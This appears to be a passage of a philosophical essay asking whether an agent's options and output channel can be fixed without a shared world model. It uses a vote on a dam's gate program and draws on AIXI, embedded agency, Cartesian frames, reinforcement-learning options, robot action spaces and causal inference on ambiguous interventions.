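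Primitive options are the strongest case for thinking that options can be free of ontology. An agent that models the world as atoms and an agent that models it as spirits could have the same number of primitive options, and nothing in those options would favour either model. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, goes further and treats the acts of will we seem to choose among as fictions. When a robot chooses $X_2$, all that really happens is that its decision module sends a signal and updates its database.

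Others think options must have content. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, defines them as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. Someone choosing where to have dinner may not know every restaurant in town, so they don't choose among all of them. A painter deciding what to paint may be choosing among pictures that don't exist yet. These examples are about what people consciously consider, whereas Schwarz doesn't think decision theory should be a theory of conscious deliberation. Schwarz accepts that people can usually reason with ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the shrub", as long as the possibilities these leave out wouldn't change the decision. Ana and Ben deliberate consciously when they discuss a ballot, so they too will mostly use ordinary descriptions, even if Schwarz is right about what goes on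 inside each of them.

### What a choice among labels needs

A primitive option gives an agent no reason to choose it. Suppose the robot's charger is to its left, so that moving left is worth 10 and staying in place is worth 0. Another command, with its own primitive proposition $N^*$, is certain to produce a result worth 6. If the robot gives probability 0.8 to moving left given $L^*$, then

$$EU(L^*)=0.8\times 10+0.2\times 0=8,$$

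and it should choose $L^*$. If it learns that the floor is slippery and the probability falls to 0.5, $L^*$ is worth only 5, and it should choose $N^*$. The two options are the same as before, but the robot's beliefs about what follows from one of them have changed.

If the robot had no such beliefs, it couldn't calculate either number. Schwarz says that an agent in this position would have "no basis for choosing one over the other". The theory assumes that agents don't value the primitive propositions for their own sake, just as someone might say "yes" to a piece of cake and "no" to a saucer of mud without generally preferring either word.

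Agents can learn what their commands do. Schwarz suggests that a robot might begin by choosing commands at random and observing the results. If its arm usually rises after $X_2$ but presses against a wall when one is in the way, the robot can learn this, but only if it can represent arms and walls. It therefore relies on an ontology when it assigns probabilities to results given $X_2$, even though $X_2$ itself has no content.

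An agent can then construct Savage's acts, which are functions from states to outcomes. If the agent is certain which outcome a primitive option would bring about in each state, the option and those beliefs together determine such a function. Schwarz suggests that this could fill a gap in economics, where theorists often start from these functions without explaining how an agent's concrete acts give rise to them. It also explains how the same digit can give rise to one Savage act for Ana and a different one for Ben.

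### Two choosers and one label

Schwarz's theory concerns a single agent, so applying it to Ana and Ben means extending it. Suppose each has ten primitive propositions, $0^*$ to $9^*$, one for each digit the program can send. Ana has probabilities for the spring's pressure given $7^*$, and Ben has probabilities for the soil's drainage given $7^*$. Their models don't share these variables, but both contain the water gauge, so Ana and Ben can compare their predictions of its reading given $7^*$ and check them against the record.

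It is less clear that Ana and Ben share $7^*$ itself. Within the robot, the wiring connects $L^*$ to $L$, and no one has to check that they match. Ana's $7^*$ and Ben's $7^*$ belong to two different minds, and neither mind is wired to the gate. As Schwarz says of the robot's command, "'$X_2$' means nothing to us". To match their propositions, Ana and Ben need something they can both observe, such as a 7 printed on the ballot. But "the program will send the digit printed here" is an ordinary proposition, and it would be false if someone had connected the wires wrongly.

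Voting also doesn't make a voter certain of the group's choice. The robot becomes certain of $L^*$ by choosing it, but if Ana votes for 7, Ben may still vote for 4, so she has to look at the count, which she might misread. The group's choice of 7 therefore fails Deliberational Certainty for each voter. Ana may have a primitive option for casting her own vote, but the option on the ballot is an ordinary proposition about which digit wins and what the program will send. Ana and Ben both accept what this proposition assumes about ballots, digits and wires, so it is neutral between them, but it lacks the absolute neutrality of $L^*$, which the robot never has to share with anyone.

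## Can the output channel of an agent inside the world be fixed without a world model?

Voters use the ballot to choose which digit the program should send to the gate. Ana and Ben can print the digits and count the votes, but some event at the dam also has to be treated as sending a digit. The program returns a value, the computer puts a voltage on a wire, a motor moves the gate, and water flows past it. Any of these events could be the program's output.

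### Channels that come with the agent

Most theories of rational agents avoid the question by starting with the channels already in place. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends out an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every program $q$ that could compute the environment's replies. At step $k$ it chooses

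$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on AIXI's actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. In the last sum, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The rest of the formula averages over the possible replies up to step $m$, on the assumption that AIXI will take the best action at each later step.

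AIXI can be uncertain about everything beyond its input and output channels, but not about the channels themselves. Its actions enter $q$ as inputs, so $q$ doesn't have to contain anything that produces them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he never has to look for himself inside it.

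AIXI couldn't find itself among its hypotheses about the world, because it considers only environments whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below, and its own behaviour is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first AIXI's hypotheses.

An obvious repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as more data to explain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version they call joint AIXI, which assumes that a single unknown process generates the whole record of actions and replies. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in an environment where every reply repeats the last action, there are sequences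 of actions for which the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct replies shrinks to zero. For ordinary AIXI in the same environment, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number, whatever actions it takes.

The failure is limited in scope. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one because it leaves some probability for the record ending. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the agent eventually learn any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The negative result also relies on an adversary choosing the actions, and joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence itself.

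Joint AIXI still has channels, which matters more for Ana and Ben. Its record alternates between actions and replies, and the theory specifies which entries are which. Reflective AIXI does the same, and it uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to make the agent no harder to compute than its environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it neatly resolves the problems they study, though it still requires unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This removes the special channels, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

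### Four candidates at the dam

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent. She is made of the same kind of stuff as her surroundings, and her action is one more fact about them, so she has no well-defined input and output channels.

The program at the dam is in Emmy's position. Suppose the gate stands at 4 and the program returns a 7.

| What counts as the output | Everything works | Someone has cut the wire | A copy runs a second dam |
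|---|---|---|---|
| The value the program returns | 7 | 7 | One value, computed twice |
| The voltage on the wire | Signal for 7 | Signal for 7, as far as the cut | One of two signals |
| The movement of the gate | To 7 | None | One of two movements |
| The flow of water | Rises | Stays the same | One of two flows |

As long as everything works, Ana and Ben can ignore the differences between the rows, because each event causes the next. But if someone cuts the wire, a person checking the software would report that the program carried out the vote, while a farmer watching the gate would report that it did not.

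An override can also make the value a program returns differ from the movement that follows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines systems in which a human can change an agent's decision before it takes effect. The paper uses one variable for the decision and another for what reaches the environment, and notes that an agent would usually do worse if it ignored how the two are related. For example, if a safety switch lowers every setting by 2, a program that aims to put the gate at 7 should return 9. Either number could reasonably be called the program's choice.

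Ana and Ben could agree to count the gate's movement as the output, since both their models contain a gate. They would then need a model of the wire and the motor to predict which outputs the program can produce. If they counted the returned value instead, they could leave out the motor, but they would need to know which patterns of charge in the computer represent a 7. Either choice relies on a model of part of the machinery.

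An agent that finds its output in its own model of the world has another problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent tries to get as much money as possible and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better and the $10 otherwise.

An agent that proved the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because logicians count an "if" sentence as true when its first part is false. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the sentence itself, so given enough time to search, it takes the $5. Alexei avoids this problem because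 he treats his button presses as inputs he can vary. Emmy has to treat hers as facts, and all but one of the actions she considers never happen.

### A second copy of the program

Suppose two branches of the river meet at the meadow, and each has its own dam. The two dams run identical copies of the program, and their gauges always agree. Each copy earns points for draining its own reservoir and loses points if either gate sends too much water to the meadow. If both gates are at 4, each copy scores 2. If both are at 7, each scores 1. If only one is at 7, its copy scores 3 and the other scores 0.

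If the program counts only its own gate as its output, it treats the other gate as part of the environment. Setting 7 then looks better whatever the other gate does, since it scores 3 instead of 2 if the other gate is set to 4, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is set to 7. Both copies reason this way, so each scores 1. But if the program's output is the result of the computation that both machines perform, the gates can't differ. The program then compares only both gates at 4 with both at 7, so it chooses 4, and each copy scores 2.

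This is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Demski and Garrabrant mention as one of the contentious problems that copies create. They note that an agent may think it controls both copies or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". Causal decision theory recommends 7, because neither gate affects the other. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have defended, recommends 4, because it tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of the function it computes, wherever that function runs. A causal decision theorist can admit that the copies would do better at 4, but will add that a copy able to change its own gate without affecting the other would do better still by changing it to 7.

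An agent that chooses the output of a computation, rather than the state of particular wires and gates, still has to know which machines run that computation to predict what will happen in the valley. This is easy when the machines are identical, but harder if the second dam's program uses different code, or rounds the gauge readings and so returns a different digit a few times a year. Someone has to decide whether that still counts as the same computation. If Ana and Ben direct the computation and not just one machine, they are also voting on the second dam, which may not have occurred to either of them.

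### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, studies the boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play Atari games often shrink the screen image before a neural network reads it. The program behaves the same way whether the shrinking counts as part of the environment or part of the agent, but the choice changes many of the quantities that theorists use to analyse the program, including the best possible policy and the value of each state.

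In Jiang's simplest example, two situations occur equally often, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If we treat this limitation as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the prediction is correct. If we treat it as part of the learner, there are two situations, and the prediction is wrong in both. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although it earns an average of 0.5 either way.

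The expected return of a fixed policy from the start doesn't depend on the boundary, since one can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Ana and Ben also score whole policies, so they can compare any two without settling the boundary, but they can't identify the best one. Suppose something in the dam's machinery sorts the 256 gauge levels into "low" and "high" before the rest of the program chooses a gate position. If the sorting is part of the program, Ana and Ben can rewrite it, and they have $10^{256}$ policies to choose from. If it is part of the dam, they have only $10^2$, which may not include the best policy from the longer list.

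Jiang's examples move the agent's boundary on the observation side. On the action side, Kenton and colleagues ask how experiments could reveal which variables are an agent's decisions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. If experimenters moved the cheese to the left and the mouse learned of this, it would change direction, so its direction is a decision and the cheese is its goal. Under certain assumptions, their algorithm finds all the decisions and goals among a given list of variables.

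The answer depends on which variables are on the list. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Someone then builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings are all on the list, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and the correctness as the goal. If the blueprint is missing, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision, and if correctness is missing, it labels the thermometer as the goal. Similarly, the digit that the program sends could be a decision in one model of the dam, and the gate's movement could be the decision in another model that leaves out the digit.

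The program may not count as an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues deny that an existing thermostat is an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. If somebody reversed the gears at the dam, a finished program would keep sending the same digits, but Ana and Ben would change their votes. By this test, the agent includes Ana and Ben, and its decision may be the vote.

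*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also depends on someone marking some variables as "mechanisms", which describe how ordinary variables behave, as the mouse's habits describe its movements. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the mechanisms are marked, but finds none in essentially the same causal model without the marks. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models, although someone still has to choose the variables.

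Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise from these results in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that deciding whether a system is an agent first requires four choices, which together make up a reference frame: where the system's boundary lies, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof for later work.

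Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". I think the objection goes too far if it means that relative facts can't be objective. A train's speed depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame can measure it and get the same answer.

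Their own test also needs a boundary around the system. It sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs, including whether they have memory and whether they adapt. A program that maps each gauge reading to a digit has no memory, but if the system also includes the reservoir and its output is the flow, the system has memory, because the flow depends on how much water earlier settings let out.

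### Options relative to a set of possible worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to describe many boundaries at once. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts $A$, a set of environments $E$, and a function that assigns a possible world from a set $W$ to each pair of an act and an environment. One can write it as a table with a row for each act and a column for each environment. *Cartesian Frames* treats acts with identical rows as the same act, because the agent's choice between them doesn't affect which world results.

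The table below compares two frames for the dam. Ana's worlds differ only in the pressure of the spring, and Ben's differ only in the state of the meadow.

| Gate position | Ana: strong spring | Ana: weak spring | Ben: clogged soil | Ben: draining soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High pressure | Low pressure | Damp | Dry |
| 5 | High pressure | Low pressure | Wet | Dry |
| 7 | Low pressure | Low pressure | Flooded | Damp |

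Ana's rows for 4 and 5 are identical, so she has two acts where Ben has three. If she also recorded the gate's position in each world, she would have three acts too. The number of acts therefore depends on how finely the worlds are described, even though the gate and the digits stay the same.

The theory's maps between frames require both frames to use the same set of worlds. To compare their acts with these maps, Ana and Ben would first have to translate their worlds into a common set, such as one that records only gate positions and gauge readings. All ten positions would then be different acts for both of them. They can do this without agreeing about springs or soil, but they must agree that gate positions and gauge readings are worth distinguishing.

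Frames can also differ in which choices belong to the agent and which belong to its environment. If Ana and Ben form a team, the team's acts may be the ten gate positions. If Ana alone is the agent, her acts are the votes she can cast, and Ben's vote is part of her environment. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that standard work on voting has individuals and the group rank the same alternatives, whereas in their theory a group can have different options from its members. The theory describes how these options are related, but it takes as given that the agent in each frame can choose freely among its acts. It doesn't determine which frame is right for the dam.

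### Interfaces without hidden states

Engineers routinely fix interfaces, and the people who use them seldom need to discuss where an agent ends. Once an interface is fixed, one can describe it without positing anything hidden. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, define an interface by the probability of each sequence of outcomes, given each sequence of actions. For one hour at the dam, these probabilities form a table of 10 digits by 256 gauge readings, or 2,560 entries. For two hours, the table has 100 rows and 65,536 columns. The tables soon become too big to write down, but no entry refers to anything hidden, such as a spring or soil.

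Rosas and colleagues treat a world model as a mechanism that could produce such an interface, and many different mechanisms can produce the same one. They prove that the record of past actions and outcomes can always serve as the model's state, so at least one model always has no unseen quantities. They compare this model to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who can't forget anything. Ana's and Ben's models might also produce the same interface. If they do, no sequence of digits and readings could distinguish them.

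This is the best evidence that Ana and Ben could share an output channel without sharing an ontology of the valley. But Rosas and colleagues take the sets of actions and outcomes as given. Their title alludes to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives its sensations from a computer, and they want to test AI systems in simulations that the systems can't distinguish from the real world. If a computer received the program's digits and returned gauge readings with the right probabilities, the interface would be the same and the program couldn't detect the change. But there would be no gate and no meadow, and Ana and Ben could lose everything they care about. Describing the interface only by its symbols leaves out what connects those symbols to the dam.

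That connection also matters when someone uses an interface to translate between models. In de Blanc's method, the map $\phi$ takes states of the agent's new model to states of the old one, and $\phi^{-1}$ goes back. For each motor symbol $x$ in the set $M$, the tables $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ give the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models. The part of de Blanc's formula that concerns actions adds up the mismatches

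$$\sum_{x\in M}\Big[D\big(T_1^{x}\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^{x}\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^{x}\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^{x}\phi^{-1}\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how badly one table approximates another. Two further terms do the same for the sensors. The search then picks the maps that make the total as small as possible.

Every term uses the same $x$ in both models and none uses the names of the states, so only the shared symbols align the models. Ana and Ben could likewise use the ten digits and the gauge readings to find out which soil conditions in Ben's model play the role of a weak spring in Ana's. If the maps fitted well, sharing actions would even help them compare outcomes.

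But the method can't check that a symbol still does the same thing. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor wants to stand at the right-hand end, and a technician secretly crosses both its motor wires and its sensor wires. The symbol for "right" now moves it left, and when it reaches the left-hand end, it senses that it is at the right-hand end. A map that reverses the corridor fits the new model as well as the ordinary map fitted the old one, so the agent goes to the wrong end and the formula shows no extra mismatch. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's motors or sensors.

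### Whose model fixed the interface

At the dam, an engineer decided that the gate should have ten positions, the program should act once an hour and the gauge should have 256 levels. The engineer needed a model of the world to do this, but it could be much smaller than Ana's or Ben's because it had to cover only a computer, some wire, a motor and a gate, and could leave out whatever feeds the river. Ana and Ben can also test this model by sending each digit in turn and watching the gate, and they may agree about the result even if they never agree about the valley.

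The engineer's model is good enough for Ana and Ben as long as it includes every difference in the program's behaviour that either of them cares about. Suppose the engineer lets the motor's controller choose how fast to turn, since the gate reaches 7 at any speed. Ben may be happy with this. But if Ana believes that a fast motor shakes the rock and closes the cracks that feed her spring, the program could send the same digits on two nights and do her very different amounts of harm. She can allow for this when she scores a policy by estimating how often the motor will turn fast, but she can't vote for a slow turn. The engineer could add separate digits for fast and slow turns, but only Ana's model of the spring gives a reason to do so.

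## Do motor commands assume less about the world than plans do?

Suppose Ana and Ben accept the ten digits as the program's output. They could vote on which digits the program should send during the next day, or on a plan such as "keep the meadow dry until tomorrow". The plan refers to a meadow and the condition it should be in, while the digits don't refer to anything in the valley. Anyone who wanted a ballot without ontological commitments would probably start with the digits.

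### Ranking a day of gate settings

The program acts once an hour, so a day's settings form a string of 24 digits. Ana and Ben can check the winning string against the program's log. But as with Schwarz's primitive options, they have no reason to choose a string until they predict its effects.

There are $10^{24}$ strings. At one per second, Ana would need about $3\times10^{16}$ years to consider them all, roughly two million times the age of the universe. A computer could search for her, since planning methods can often find a good string without listing them all. The computer would need Ana's model of the spring, but Ben could score the string it found with his own model, as he would score any policy.

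Someone still has to shorten the list enough for two people to discuss it. Ana might group the strings by how much water they release at night, while Ben might group them by their longest run of high settings. A ballot with one string from each of Ana's groups would contain only digits, but her model would have determined which differences between strings the ballot covered.

A plan is easier to judge than a motor command, but harder to define precisely. Ana and Ben can say at once whether they want a dry meadow, but they have to agree on where the meadow ends, how dry it must be and whether a puddle at noon would matter.

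The digits also sit above the lowest level of command. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at which a program can direct a robot arm: the currents or torques in the motors, the angles of the joints, and the position and tilt of the hand. When a program sets a joint angle, a separate controller works out how to drive the motor. Similarly, the digit 7 names a gate position and leaves the turning to the motor's controller. Like a plan, it can succeed or fail, depending on whether the gate reaches 7. Feng and colleagues say that researchers seldom train programs to output torques, partly because such programs need too much data. Many of the "motor commands" in robotics are therefore already small plans, with targets that the robot has to reach.

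### Plans made of commands

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, worked out a standard way to build longer courses of action from single commands. They called such a course of action an "option", a narrower use of the word than in decision theory. It has three parts, $\langle I,\pi,\beta\rangle$:

- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
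- $\pi$ is a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state.

If the agent starts the option in state $s_t$, it picks an action using $\pi$, and the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The option then ends with probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$. Otherwise, the agent picks another action using $\pi$. One of their examples is opening a door. The agent may start only where there is a door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. In another, a robot docks with its battery charger. The robot may start only when it can see the charger, and it stops when it has docked or lost sight of the charger.

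Ben could write an option of this sort for the dam. It starts in any state where the soil is clogged, holds the gate at 2, and stops when the soil drains freely. If the soil has a one-in-four chance of clearing each hour, the option lasts $1/0.25=4$ hours on average. Ana can hold the gate at 2, but her model has no states in which soil is clogged, so she can't tell when the option should start or stop.

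Ben could rewrite the option without mentioning soil, as "Hold the gate at 2 for four hours." Sutton and colleagues make time limits possible by letting the policy and the termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Ana can follow the rewritten option as easily as Ben can, because it refers only to a digit and a clock. But Ben chose four hours because of what he believes about the soil. If the soil clears after one hour, the rewritten option will keep the gate at 2 for another three hours, which the original would not have done.

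Sutton and colleagues also treat a single command as an option that lasts exactly one step and is available only in states where the agent can take that action. If ice has locked the gate, Ana and Ben may need to agree on whether "set the gate to 7" is available that hour. They need much less of a shared model for this than for "clear the soil", because it concerns only the gate and the ice.

### What designers call primitive

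The theory of options starts from a lowest level of "primitive" actions, but the person who builds the model decides which actions belong there. Sutton and colleagues' examples include muscle twitches and joint torques. The 15 "primitive actions" in *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated household where programs practise chores such as making tea, are very different. Three are for moving around and twelve are for handling objects, including "open", "cook" and "slice".

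Sutton and colleagues treated opening a door as a course of several actions, but in this simulation opening something is a single action. A physical robot would need many joint movements to slice an apple. The simulated agent needs only one command, because the program records whether each item of food is sliced and the designers wrote a rule for changing that record. "Slice" is therefore primitive only in that the agent can't break it into smaller steps. Its meaning depends on the designers' decisions about which objects are food and what state a knife leaves them in.

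Jin and colleagues also offer a second action space for agents that carry several objects at once. Because "drop" would be ambiguous for such an agent, this version pairs each action with an object and leaves out pairs that make no sense, such as slicing a refrigerator. This removes the ambiguity by putting more of the designers' ontology into the list of actions, which ranges from 5 actions for installing a printer to 54 for preparing a salad.

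### One command on different machines

Sending the same command to different robots can show how much of the motion the command itself determines. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They converted the actions used for training into vectors of seven numbers, three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. But they didn't align the robots' coordinate systems, and the numbers were positions on some robots and speeds on others, so "the same action vector may induce very different motions for different robots".

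Training on the pooled data still helped. O'Neill and colleagues tested a robot on skills that appeared in another robot's data but not in its own. A large model trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model of the same size trained without the other robots' data. When they removed that other robot's recordings from the pool, success fell to 42.8%. The models also received camera images, which probably helped them identify which robot they were controlling. A shared format can therefore be useful even when its numbers mean different things for different robots, as long as the model can get their meaning from something else.

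More recent work has tried to give different robots actions that mean the same thing. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) simulated two robots, one with six joints in each arm and the other with seven. Each robot demonstrated three tasks that the other did not, such as pressing a stapler. The researchers trained one policy on all the demonstrations and then tested each robot on the other's tasks.

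The researchers compared joint commands and hand movements with "latent actions", which are codes learned from video. One network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Each robot has its own decoder, which turns the codes into commands for its joints. In some versions, they also trained the codes to be similar whenever the robots' movements were similar.

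| Actions that the robots share | Success on the other robot's tasks |
|---|---|
| Joint commands, padded to equal length | 24.0% |
| Changes in the hand's position and tilt | 26.0% |
| Codes learned from video alone | 36.0% |
| Codes matched by joint movement, within each robot | 46.0% |
| Codes matched by hand movement, within each robot | 53.0% |
| Codes matched by hand movement, within and between robots | 61.3% |

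The padded joint commands have the same format on both robots, but they gave the worst result. The best result came from using a standard for when two robots have made the same movement. Alvarez and colleagues couldn't get this standard from the joints, because similarity between joint movements is well defined only within one robot. They compared hand movements instead, which makes sense for pressing a stapler but would be a poor choice for reaching around a shelf, where two robots' hand movements could match while one robot's elbow knocked over a vase.

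The best level of description also depends on which robots share it. Feng and colleagues ran more than 13,000 trials on physical robots, as well as tests in simulation. With the stronger of their two learning methods, programs that commanded changes in joint angles scored an average of 88.0, compared with 82.9 for programs that commanded changes in hand position. But when they trained on two kinds of robot, hand positions became more competitive and sometimes did better. The hand's position leaves out the details of each arm, so it is easier to share between robots but gives a program less control over any particular arm.

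Other researchers share only the parts of the action space that match across robots. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, use the same number for opening and closing the gripper on every robot but keep separate numbers for arms that bend differently. They warn that padding every robot's commands to the same length can align "coordinates with different physical meanings". After further training on data from a humanoid robot that was new to it, their model succeeded on 54.0% of tasks, compared with 48.8% for a similar model without their preparatory training. That preparatory training included other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shared gripper command alone. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) similarly uses one large action space for many robots and switches off the parts that a given robot lacks.

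Learned codes can also carry assumptions that nobody chose. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) reports that its codes unify different robots better than explicit action labels do, and that the codes represent the direction the hand moves across the image. The same code could therefore stand for a different movement in the room if someone moved the camera. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) studies animated characters, some with no joints or skeleton, and cautions that recovering the right code from a generated video doesn't show that the character performed the intended motion. The character might only slide across the screen in the same direction as the original.

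For Ana and Ben, the closest case would be a second dam with a gate from another manufacturer. They could send a 7 to both gates, but to say whether the gates had done the same thing, they would have to decide whether to compare their angles, the sizes of their openings or the amounts of water they released.

### Plans with several versions

A plan can name a result without specifying how to achieve it. Causation researchers have examined this problem closely, because different ways of producing the same result can differ in their other effects.

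Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that theories of causation usually assume it doesn't matter how one sets a variable to a given value. They imagine researchers who know about total cholesterol but not about its two components, HDL and LDL. In the example, HDL protects against heart disease but causes another illness, Disease 1, while LDL causes heart disease.

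| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease | Risk of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A patient with high total cholesterol has a 30% risk of heart disease. Lowering the total to medium by reducing LDL cuts the risk to 10%, but lowering it to medium by reducing HDL raises the risk to 80%. Both treatments carry out the plan "lower total cholesterol to medium", so the plan has no single effect on heart disease.

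Medical records wouldn't solve the problem. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12% of people have medium cholesterol with high HDL, and 32% have medium cholesterol with high LDL. Among everyone with medium cholesterol, the risk of heart disease is

$$\frac{0.12\times0.1+0.32\times0.8}{0.12+0.32}\approx0.61.$$

Someone who relied on this figure would advise against lowering high cholesterol, even though one way of lowering it would cut the patient's risk by two thirds. A randomised trial could also mislead, because it would measure the effect of whichever treatment the doctors used and wouldn't show that another treatment could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the hidden components, or admitting that one can't tell.

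*Does obesity shorten life* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) similarly argues that different ways of changing someone's body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, may lead to different risks of death even if the resulting BMI is the same. *Paper 1* (Jones, 2024), a summary of the article, describes its thought experiment of three trials, which test exercise, a diet, and both together. All three lower BMI and mortality, but mortality differs between them. Each trial therefore measures the effect of its own programme rather than the effect of obesity as such.

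According to Jones, an analyst who wants a single figure for obesity from population records can assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. Otherwise, the analyst has to imagine an intervention that changes the causes of BMI in the proportions found among people who aren't obese. In the cholesterol example, matching the population would mean giving 12 patients high HDL for every 32 with high LDL. That would produce the 61% risk, but no doctor would want to do it.

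Some epidemiologists think this demand for precision goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) objects that researchers would have to stop treating conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully. Replying to critics of that article, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (*Authors' Reply*, 2016) also ask what makes an intervention well defined. "Exercise" covers both swimming and running, and "running" covers many speeds and distances, so it isn't obvious how specific the definition must be.

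This objection is strong when the aim is to explain why people died, since a researcher can learn that obesity is dangerous before knowing how best to treat it. It is weaker when people are choosing what to do, because somebody will have to carry out the winning proposal in one particular way, and the results may depend on which way.

### "Deploy this policy"

A policy assigns a digit to every history of gauge readings, so it looks much more exact than "lower total cholesterol". But the instruction "deploy this policy" leaves open when the engineer should install it, how full the reservoir should be at the time, and whether to install it at the second dam as well.

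Suppose Ben thinks that the present policy has a 10% chance of flooding the meadow this month. He thinks the new policy has a 25% chance if the engineer installs it while the reservoir is full, but only a 4% chance if the engineer lowers the water first. If he gives probability $q$ to a full reservoir, his estimate for the proposal is

$$0.25q+0.04(1-q)=0.04+0.21q.$$

This is below 10% if $q$ is less than $2/7$, or about 29%. Someone who shared Ben's model of the soil but had a lower opinion of the engineer could reasonably vote the other way. Ana might expect an 8% chance of flooding whatever the engineer does, because she thinks floods depend on the spring. She would find the proposal precise enough and see no point in splitting it into two options, as Ben might want to.

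Ana could say that every option leaves something out, and that this is harmless as long as all the versions have similar effects. Spirtes and Scheines give a modified example that supports her, in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a risk of 10% for low, 30% for medium and 80% for high. Every way of reaching a medium total then gives a 30% risk, so a doctor who cares only about heart disease can ignore the difference between HDL and LDL. But the risk of Disease 1 is still 90% with high HDL and 20% with low HDL. Whether the vagueness matters therefore depends on which outcomes a person cares about.

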